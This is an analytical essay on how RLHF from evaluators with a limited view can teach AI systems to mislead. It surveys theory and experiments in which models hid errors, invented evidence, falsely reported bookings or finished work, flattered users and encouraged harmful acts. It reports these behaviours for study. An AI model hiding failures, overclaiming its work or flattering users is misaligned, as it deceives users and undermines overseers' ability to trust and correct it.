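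In the NumPy example, the requirement that returns be sums of rewards removes the ambiguity. The evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped NumPy or installed it quietly, but she can recognise every other course of events. The agent might do nothing, or it might try to install NumPy without Python and fail visibly. The engineers can infer the penalty for an error from her comparisons of these two. The penalty must be the same after Python is installed, so the return of skipping NumPy at that point is the return of failing visibly plus the penalty. The engineers also know how she values the ambiguous log on average, so they can work out the return of a quiet success.

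When ambiguity remains, correcting for beliefs can lead to a worse choice than ordinary RLHF would make. Suppose two outcomes that look alike are both worth 4, and a third, which looks different, is worth 5. Ordinary RLHF infers 4, 4 and 5, and correctly chooses the third. A corrected method could infer 9, -1 and 5, which fits the feedback equally well if the evaluator considers the two lookalike outcomes equally likely, and choose the first. Lang and colleagues give a general version of this example. They leave open how a system should choose among the returns that fit the feedback, or how cautious it should be when it cannot tell which is right.

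### Testing the correction

They tested the correction on both installation tasks with a simulated evaluator. They trained the reward model on the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of trajectories, and the corrected version also used the evaluator's exact belief matrix. The table shows what the agent learned to do under each method after installing the drivers or Python.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about an ambiguous log | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected RLHF | Best policy |
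|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Try it and log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip it | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Use the verbose log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and the correction led to the best policy in three. The theory allows the failure in the first row because the CUDA example has return ambiguity. But the second row has it too, and the researchers attribute the success there to luck. All ten training runs in each case gave the same policy, so the training method presumably happened to settle on a harmless reward function among those that fit. The two clear successes are both in the task without ambiguity. These results support the theorem well but give little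 evidence about larger tasks, where nobody would have the belief matrix.

Engineers would at best have an estimate of B. Lang and colleagues therefore prove that small errors in it do limited harm, provided there is no return ambiguity. Let rho be a bound on the size of the error in the assumed belief matrix. If rho is small enough, the inferred return function G~ satisfies

size of (G~ - G) ≤ rho × size of G × Q.

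Q is a polynomial that depends on the true belief matrix. The same bound applies to the error in any policy's value, so the regret of the policy that looks best under G~ is at most twice this bound.

The bound is useful only if Q is not too large, which depends on how well the evaluator can tell outcomes apart. In one of the paper's examples, two outcomes are worth -1 and 2, and the evaluator sees a signal that is right two times in three. If she starts with even odds, she expects 0 after one signal and 1 after the other. This difference of 1 is the true difference of 3 multiplied by 2/3 - 1/3, which is 1/3. Engineers who know this can divide by 1/3 and recover the 3. If they think she believes the signal is right 65 percent of the time, they divide by 0.3 and get 3.33, which is close to 3.

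If the signal is right only 51 percent of the time and she knows it, her expectations differ by 0.06. Engineers who assume 52 percent infer a difference of 1.5, and those who assume 49 percent infer -3, which reverses her preference. Here, an error of two percentage points is too large for the theorem to apply.

A noisy signal like this is still easier to deal with than no signal, because enough comparisons can average it out even if it is often wrong. But comparisons cannot separate two outcomes that always look the same to the evaluator unless other trajectories help, as in the NumPy example. Under suitable conditions, engineers can even recover the returns without knowing which signals the evaluator saw, as long as they know how often each outcome produces each signal.

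More comparisons do not correct a wrong belief model, though. Zolnouri and Cayci prove a related result for the case in which the machine, not the evaluator, sees only part of the state and has to estimate the rest. Their bound on the error in the reward has one part that shrinks with more comparisons and another that comes from the machine's inexact model of the hidden states. The second part shrinks only if that model improves.

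### An evaluator who knows the policy

Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator is not misled on average (J_obs equals J) if she knows the agent's policy and the environment and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. For example, if she knows that the agent always suppresses errors, she will interpret a log that shows only the drivers as a failure worth -5. With a 50 percent chance of success, hiding errors then seems to be worth 3, its true value.

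The researchers call this case unrealistic. It would be hard to use in RLHF even with very well-informed evaluators, because their beliefs would have to change with every policy they judged, and the policy keeps changing during training. An evaluator who has learned that agents hide failures, and applies this to every log, will assign a value of -5 instead of 1 to an agent that sensibly stopped. When CUDA has a 10 percent chance of working, her well-founded suspicion leads to overjustification.

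Changing how she turns her beliefs into ratings doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a thorough search by Ana's assistant is worth 5 to her and a quick one is worth 3, but both lead to the same confirmation email. 5 percent of the time, the thorough search instead ends in an error message worth 0, so it is worth 4.75 on average. If Ana rates the email above the error message, ordinary RLHF trains the assistant to do the quick search, which always produces the email. If she rates the error message higher, it trains the assistant to produce errors. If she rates them equally, it doesn't favor any of these behaviors. Lang and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that sometimes no rule for giving feedback would lead ordinary RLHF to the best policy.

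She could instead get more information. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings based on partial observations with a few expensive ones based on everything that happened. They also suggest letting evaluators question the system about what it did. But the system would have to be trained to answer, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that this training can fail. If an evaluator makes mistakes in training and a system can learn to predict them, a sufficiently capable system is guaranteed to generalise undesirably. There is still a risk if she makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, because the system may have learned to predict her verdict instead of reporting the truth.

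*RLHS* (2025) objects that Lang and colleagues leave out what happens to the user after the interaction ends. Ana's non-refundable fare, for example, does her no harm until she has to cancel. One could extend the trajectory in the model to include the cancellation, and the theorems would still apply, but this would not help if she gives her rating on the day of the booking, before she can know whether she will have to cancel.

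The belief matrix is the least realistic part of the model. A state includes every file and process on the computer, and nobody who reads a log assigns probabilities to all the ways these could have changed. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach. Li and colleagues object that someone still has to specify such beliefs by hand, and that the beliefs do not carry over to open-ended tasks. This is a strong objection to the correction but a much weaker one to the warning about ordinary RLHF, because an evaluator with cruder beliefs can still mistake a hidden failure for a sensible decision to stop. Lang and colleagues also cite experiments in which RLHF produced deceptive behaviour when the human evaluators had limited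 time.

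## What experiments and deployed systems show

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes early tests of learning from comparisons on simulated robots. About 900 choices between short video clips, which took less than an hour, taught one robot to do a backflip. Another robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This seems to fit the theorem on deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues proved seven years later.

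The developers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped evaluators judge depth. Since a better view was enough, the evaluators' mistakes probably came from missing information, not carelessness or lack of skill. But this is an anecdote, with no count of how often the trick appeared with and without the lines.

### Three minutes to judge an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of RLHF on real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with about seven billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators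 judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions and 250 programming problems. They did not know which model had produced each output, and they earned more for correct judgements.

For the questions, the training rewards came from two reward models, one fitted to other people's judgements of similar arguments and one fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the rewards came from an automatic grader that ran only the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually write two or three simple tests themselves.

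RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more often correct.

| Task and training reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
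| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up giving the wrong verdict more than half of the time, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF, so they weren't trying less hard. The result for programs is the least certain, because it comes from only ten evaluators and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

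After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs also became harder to read. In one example, the programs written before and after RLHF were both wrong, but evaluators spotted the mistake in the earlier one because its structure was clear. The later program passed all three tests the evaluators wrote for it, but only 32.6 percent of the full test set, compared with 58.1 percent for the earlier one.

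This is good evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing, but it does not isolate the effect of missing information. The evaluators had the whole passage and could run the programs, but they lacked time and perhaps skill. Lack of time can have a similar effect to a limited view, since someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through only about a fifth of such a passage in three minutes. More time would help that reader but not Ana, because her confirmation email does not show which airlines the assistant skipped.

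Wen and colleagues also trained models with a correct reward, which counted only right answers and programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the effect. Flaws in the original rewards mattered, but the experiment does not show which ones. The reward models may have reproduced people's weaknesses, and a grader that runs only two tests is crude regardless of those weaknesses.

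Also in 2024, Denison and colleagues studied whether a model that had learned to flatter people would progress to more serious misconduct, such as secretly altering a checklist. Wen and colleagues point out that the training rewards were deliberately flawed and guided the model towards known kinds of misbehaviour, and that the study did not test whether the result misled people. According to Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the more serious tampering was very rare, even with this carefully designed training. The study is therefore evidence about what models can learn from bad graders, but only weak evidence about evaluators with a limited view.

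### Errors hidden from the user

In one task designed by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error, but the user sees neither the attempt nor the error. Another language model played the users and gave the chatbot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The chatbot was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already been through safety training. Within a few rounds of training on this feedback, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should travel at all, or to carry on as if it hadn't tried to book yet.

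The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk them out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect.

In a therapy task, the simulated users could read everything that mattered, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging violence, theft or drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving other users appropriate advice. The problem was some users' poor judgement, so a better view of the chatbot's actions would not have helped.

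Training over as many as ten conversation steps did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two, although longer conversations should in theory give a chatbot more opportunity to manipulate people. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. The harmful chatbots also often scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which mainly shows that these tests can miss the problem.

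The booking task resembles Lang and colleagues' example of hidden installation errors, but no version of the task let users see the error, so we can't tell how much difference hiding it made. The simulated users also tended to punish any mention of an error, so they might have taught the chatbot to discourage travel even if they had seen everything.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

The experiment in *RLHS* varies what the evaluator knows. For example, a shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution can choose one of three or buy nothing. The chatbot has a table of the televisions' features, which the shopper can't see. In one version of the training, the shopper rates the chatbot immediately after deciding. In the other, the shopper learns whether the product meets the requirement before rating the chatbot.

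A language model played the shoppers and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. Shoppers scored -1 for buying a product that did not meet their requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with 1 for the cheapest. One chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, but its shoppers' average score was -0.71. The version trained on feedback that took the outcome into account had an average rating of 0.41, and its shoppers' average score was 0.18. In one conversation, the first version claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the second correctly said that none did.

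The researchers then recruited 200 people to try chatbots trained in these two ways. Participants rated the chatbot twice, and those who had bought something could return it after learning whether it met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
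| Average score of the purchases | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Immediate feedback did less damage outside shopping, and the damage varied more between tests. It lowered accuracy from 0.57 to 0.50 on one test of factual questions, but only from 0.44 to 0.43 on average in a separate set of hallucination tests.

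This study comes closest of these to isolating the effect of missing information, because the evaluator, the task and the training method stay the same while knowledge of the outcome changes. But simulated shoppers provided the feedback for training, and people only judged the finished chatbots. Learning how a purchase turned out also differs from seeing what the chatbot did.

### The GPT-4o update

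The results from 2017 and 2024 are dated because most of the language models tested were small and answered in a message or two, while current agents can work for hours before reporting back. Evidence from systems in wide use is more recent but less informative about causes.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, which flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

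OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

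Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but this was weak reassurance because those trials also relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

This case doesn't isolate the effect of missing information either. Users could read the full answers, though they often couldn't know whether the advice was sound or where it would lead. Many may simply have enjoyed the praise, just as people engage with posts they say they don't want. OpenAI also changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

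### Work that agents say is finished

Coding agents provide better evidence of false reports because researchers can compare what an agent says it did with a record of its actions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from a random sample of real sessions and found that 37.24 percent contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

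They also studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. In 69.3 percent of the claims they classified, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done" while the user's request was still pending. Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded working time (median 5.57 minutes).

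Asking a coding agent to check its work again doesn't always help. In a case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, a developer asked an agent to verify a task item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were complete and the feature worked. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because a column was missing from the database.

If agents' false reports were ordinary mistakes, we would expect some of them to understate the work. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, found nine reports that contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. The sample is small, but the pattern fits what we would expect if training rewards the appearance of success.

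*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviews of documents and code. Each model could fit all the files into its working memory, and the researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs.

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Share of the 774 runs |
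|---|---|
| Claimed to have reviewed everything | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of them, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their users knew the review was incomplete. The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

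Smyth and colleagues did not test what causes the false claims. They suggest that evaluators who can't check the work may prefer reports that sound complete. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, and so never learned the difference between finishing and claiming to finish. Automatic graders could also be responsible. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. But in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews, the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed the review was complete or didn't mention that something was missing.

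Some figures from developers are more encouraging. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports a test from one of Anthropic's system cards in which models summarised a coding session with failed tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for the newer Claude Fable 5. In Smyth and colleagues' study, however, Fable 5 gave misleading reports after 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. This may be because the failures were easy to see in the coding session, whereas in a long review the model had to keep track of files it had never opened.

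Other developers' figures are less specific. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, but those flags cover other misbehaviour as well as false reports. Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models, for example when the system prompt included instructions to lie.

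An evaluator with the full record can still miss false claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both the reports and the records and asked it to find false claims, without further guidance. It found 60 percent of them. A detector that used the same model and the same material, but with guidance on the common kinds of false claim, found 87 percent and raised fewer false alarms.

### How to separate the causes

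A decisive experiment would vary what evaluators see during training while keeping their time and skill the same. Researchers could train copies of one agent, each on ratings from one of two randomly chosen groups. The first group would see which files the agent had opened but not its test results, and the second would see the test results but not the files. Both would have equal time and read logs of about the same length. The researchers would then check each agent's reports against the full records.

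If missing information is the main cause, the first agent should make more false claims about tests, and the second should make more about files. If haste or lack of skill is the main cause, both agents should make false claims about much the same things. Two more groups could see the full log, one with a few minutes to read it and the other with no time limit, to show how much time matters when nothing is hidden. Replacing the people in one group with an automatic grader that saw the same log would test for flaws in the grader. The researchers would also need to measure false claims before this training, because the agent might already have learned to make them.

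## Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If engineers know that an evaluator approved of a robot hand because it seemed to be holding an object, they can treat her approval as approval of grasping. The correction by Lang and colleagues works this way, but it requires the evaluator's full belief matrix. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré replace the matrix with her beliefs about a few features she cares about.

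### Features instead of whole histories

Suppose Ana cares about two features of a booking, how thoroughly the assistant searched and whether the fare is refundable. Each feature has a true strength in every trajectory, and Lang and Forré call the rule that assigns these strengths the person's ontology. Her feature beliefs are the strengths she thinks are present after reading a particular email. If L_i(s) is the true strength of feature i in trajectory s, e_i(o) is the strength she perceives after observation o, and R_i is how much she values the feature, then

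true return of s = sum over i of L_i(s) R_i

rating of o = sum over i of e_i(o) R_i.

The values R_i are the same in both formulas. Engineers who know her beliefs can work out the values from her ratings and then use them to score what really happened. Her beliefs may be wrong because the email left something out or because she misunderstood something she could see. The model therefore also covers a programmer who reads a whole program and misses the bug.

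Say the first email announces that the assistant found the best fare and doesn't mention refunds. Ana believes the search was thorough and the fare is not refundable, which gives strengths of (1, 0). A second email adds that the ticket is refundable, so she now believes the strengths are (1, 1). If she rates the emails 3 and 5, a thorough search is worth 3 to her and a refundable fare is worth 2. But before sending the first email, the assistant had checked only a fifth of the airlines, so the true strengths were (0.2, 0). Ordinary RLHF assigns this search a return of 3, while the corrected return is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

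The calculation fails if Ana judges everything by how professional an email looks. A polished email makes her believe (1, 1) and a plain one (0.5, 0.5), and she rates them 5 and 2.5. These belief vectors are parallel, so the plain email gets half the rating of the polished one whatever her values are. The engineers learn only that the two values add up to 5. Values of 3 and 2 fit, but so do 0 and 5. If the assistant has to choose between a thorough search for a non-refundable fare and a quick search for a refundable one, Ana would prefer the thorough search if her values are 3 and 2, but the quick one if they are 0 and 5.

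Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no return ambiguity, meaning that every set of values that fits the ratings gives each trajectory the same return. They prove that a model is complete if the true strengths of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of belief vectors. The return is then the same weighted sum of the ratings. With Ana's first two emails, a quick search for a refundable fare has strengths (0, 1), which is (1, 1) minus (1, 0), so its return is 5 - 3 = 2. Even parallel beliefs are enough if every possible booking has both features at equal strength.

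The evaluator doesn't have to be right every time. In an example adapted from the paper, an evaluator overlooks a security hole in a program and rates the program 2. If she never notices a security hole anywhere, her ratings are compatible with any value for security holes, including a positive one. But if she spots one in an otherwise identical program and rates that program -3, the engineers can infer that a security hole lowers her rating by 5 and correct the first rating to -3. To do this, they must know that the first program has a hole and that she missed it.

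Prior knowledge can sometimes replace missing observations. In another of the paper's examples, a child rates three stories, none of them scary. Her ratings show that she values moral lessons at -1. If the engineers assume that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, they can infer that she values scariness at 1, but this value will be wrong if the assumption is wrong.

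### Covering an unknown model

Nobody knows which features Ana uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a richer model can replace hers. A model covers hers if, whatever values she places on her features, it can reproduce both the return of every trajectory and the rating of every observation. If the covering model is also complete, any values for its features that fit her ratings give the true returns, so the engineers don't need to know her features.

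For example, the engineers might track the airlines and the dates that the assistant checked, while Ana thinks only of thoroughness, which is the average of the two. Her value of 3 for thoroughness becomes 1.5 for airlines and 1.5 for dates, so the richer model can represent her preferences. However, it needs more varied evidence. If both of her emails suggest that the assistant checked every airline and every date, values of 3 for airlines and 0 for dates fit her ratings equally well. A search of 40 percent of the airlines and no alternative dates could then be worth either 0.6 or 1.2. A third email saying that the assistant had checked every airline but no alternative dates would show which values are right, because she would rate it 1.5, not 3.

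Restricting the values can also help. Lang and Forré describe a robot hand that has to press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell the upper squares from the lower ones. A model with a separate reward for each position could add 1 for pressing the button in one position and subtract 1 in its mirror image without changing any expected rating. Requiring mirror images to have the same reward removes this ambiguity.

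### Taking the features from a language model

Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to supply the features. Its activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output, would serve as feature strengths. The procedure would go like this:

1. Give the model only what the evaluator saw, and record its activations.
2. Find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts her ratings.
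3. Give the model the full record, and use the same weights to score what really happened.
4. Train the policy on these scores.

This resembles ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives only the evaluator's view during training. If an email leaves out the fare conditions, the model cannot connect Ana's approval with them. Activations may be able to cover her features, since research shows that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of activations.

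The procedure is less promising when the model understands more than the evaluator. If it detects a security hole that she missed, step 2 may lead it to treat security holes as something she likes. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since a model may imitate a person's answers without its activations changing to match. The engineers fit the weights to emails, but the weights also have to work on full records. Fitting them to comparisons would add another problem by leaving a constant undetermined. This is harmless if the feature strengths always add up to the same total, but the totals for activations usually vary.

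Lang and Forré report no experiments, and there seems to be no published test of their proposal yet. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested the simpler idea of describing the evaluator to the model in words. In one experiment, a model judged users' answers to addition problems. Training rewarded it for accepting wrong answers, and the reward was higher when the prompt described a more suggestible evaluator. The researchers then tested the model with a prompt that had not appeared in training, describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. The model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without the descriptions, but three of the nine training runs brought no improvement.

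In their other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted answers, which lowered its share of even-handed answers from 82 to 49.8 percent. Labelling the slant raised the share to 64.8 percent, reversing only about half of the drop.

### When the machine sees only signals

The machine in Lang and Forré's model eventually reads the full record, but the one Zolnouri and Cayci study has to rely on filtering, which means updating a belief after every new signal. For example, when Ana clicked on a business-class fare, the probability that her employer was paying for her flights rose from 0.5 to about 0.86. Before her next trip, the assistant allows for a change of payer. If the payer stays the same 90 percent of the time, the probability falls to 0.79. Another business-class click would then raise it to 0.96, while an economy click would lower it to 0.62.

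The assistant has to estimate all the figures in this calculation, so each update adds some error to a belief that already contains errors from earlier ones. These errors stay under control if the hidden state changes enough for old beliefs to stop mattering. Zolnouri and Cayci express this as a mixing condition,

alpha = (1 - kP)(4 - 3kS) < 1.

Here kP is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states, and kS is the smallest overlap between the signal probabilities in any two states. An overlap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If each update adds an error of at most c, the expected error in the belief never exceeds c/(1 - alpha).

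Ana's example fails the condition. The overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for the payer and 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 for the clicks, which makes alpha 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. If the payer stayed the same only 65 percent of the time, alpha would be 0.75, and the error could never exceed four times c. When the condition fails, the theorem gives no guarantee, though errors won't necessarily grow. A person's budget or mistrust of trains may last for years, so the condition excludes many hidden facts an assistant would want to track.

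The machine then fits a reward to people's comparisons, using its beliefs in place of the true states. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in the reward weights is at most

√(d/N)/rho + T B epsilon/√zeta + r√zeta.

The first part comes from having too few comparisons; d is the number of features and N is the number of comparisons. The second comes from modelling the hidden state wrongly; epsilon is the average error in the beliefs, T is the number of steps in each trajectory, and B is an upper limit on the size of the features. The third comes from regularisation by a constant zeta, which keeps the bound well defined when the comparisons hardly vary in some features; r is an upper limit on the size of the weights. With the recommended zeta, the second and third parts shrink in proportion to √epsilon, so halving them requires reducing epsilon to about a quarter of its value.

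Rho is the lowest slope of the Boltzmann choice curve over the possible differences in return, and it makes the bound very loose for long tasks. With the feature and weight limits used in the experiments, 1/rho is 9.5 for ten-step trajectories but about 485 million for hundred-step trajectories.

The theory also assumes that people's choices follow the average reward under the correct belief, even though Ana knows who is paying. Suppose a direct flight is worth 2 to her on her employer's money and -1 on her own, compared with 0 for staying at home. If the correct belief gives a probability of 0.86 that her employer is paying, the theory predicts that she will choose the flight 83 percent of the time. If she knows who is paying, she will choose it 79 percent of the time on average across such cases.

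All the experiments are synthetic. In randomly generated models with 20 hidden states, the error in the beliefs rose at first and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. To test reward learning, Zolnouri and Cayci added errors of a chosen size directly to the features instead of running a filter. They used 10 to 50,000 simulated comparisons. The error in the reward fell with more comparisons and generally rose with larger errors in the beliefs.

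### Paying for a better view, or waiting for one

Engineers can pay for some ratings by people who see everything, instead of modelling what evaluators miss. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied a similar trade-off using questions with known answers. They set notional prices of 10 cents for an unreliable label from a small language model and a dollar for an accurate label. They then trained a larger model on the unreliable labels first and the accurate ones second.

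| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A mixture worked best when the budget covered many cheap labels but too few accurate ones. Adding two worked examples to the prompt improved accuracy by up to 5 points at the same cost.

The main difficulty for an assistant like Ana's is that the costly ratings have to include the hidden failures. If one booking in 200 has a hidden problem, 100 random audits will find none 61 percent of the time. Mallen and Belrose also tried buying accurate labels for the examples on which the model was least confident. This raised accuracy by about 2 points at the $257 budget, which is no more than the variation between runs. It might not help much with misleading emails either, because a model that has learned to treat them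 as accurate would have high confidence in its answer.

Waiting for the outcome can also give evaluators a better view, and in the 2025 shopping experiment it greatly reduced regretted purchases. But it only helps if the outcome exposes the fault. If Ana cancels one trip in twenty, her ratings after the other nineteen will not reflect the risk of a non-refundable fare. She may never learn that an airline the assistant skipped had a cheaper flight. Late ratings also slow training, and they may arrive after the version of the assistant they describe is no longer in use.

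### Asking the model what it knows

The assistant may have the information that Ana lacks. Getting a model to report such information, even when nobody can check the answer, is called eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. As Harris and colleagues explain, training might produce a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents internally, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. Both give the same answers wherever people's conclusions are correct, so training on those cases cannot distinguish between them.

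In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates the problem in a simple game. He trained a language model to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict the bit. On trials with an ally, the true bit and the expected answer always match, so we cannot tell from the labels which of them the probe has learned, just as we could not separate Ana's two values when her beliefs were parallel.

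When he applied this probe to trials with a rival, it ranked almost every pair of trials in the wrong order. A trial with a bit of 1 scored higher than one with a bit of 0 only 0.6 percent of the time. Fitting the probe to both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, raised this to 100 percent. The information was therefore still in the activations, although the probe may have just detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. This solution also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving people, which evaluators with a limited view cannot provide.

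Evidence on whether probes carry over to new cases is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that they generalise reasonably well with limited supervision. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that they become significantly worse when a task requires a few more steps, which is a concern for agents that work for hours.

Other methods need no labels for the difficult cases. Some look for a pattern in the activations that gives opposite scores to a statement and its negation, while others learn from easy questions and apply the result to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both kinds under less favourable conditions. In one test, the methods were meant to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, but most picked up political leaning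 instead, which was more prominent in the model's activations. They also tried training sets of mostly correct examples, and questions with no definite answer. No method was reliable under any of these conditions, and combining methods helped only partly.

Researchers have had more success with models that hide a specific fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information, such as the fact that the user is a woman, while denying that they knew it. Another language model then tried to guess the secret, and the researchers could check its guesses because they had planted the secrets. The most effective techniques supplied the opening words of the trained model's reply and let it continue, which often led it to reveal the secret.

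## Assistants and people who each know something the other does not

The models in those last experiments hid facts because researchers had trained them to. But even an assistant that has exactly the same goals as Ana may do best by hiding something from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves this for assistance games in which each player sees only part of the state.

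Ordinary RLHF can teach an assistant to hide its errors, but an assistant that shares the person's goal has a reason to reveal them. Suppose an assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half of the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and -2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth -0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has succeeded, and the average rises to 0.5.

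### Three reasons to hide something

Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if some other action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could turn the first into the second, but not the second into the first. Removing an airline from Ana's search results is an example, because she could cross it out herself but could not put it back.

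An assistant may interfere with what a person sees in order to pass on what it knows. In one example, a person asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which work with her other software. If the list shows four versions and one is compatible, she has a 25 percent chance of picking it. An assistant that can only hide entries should hide the other three. She doesn't need to know that it hid them, because she will install the right version if she takes the short list at face value.

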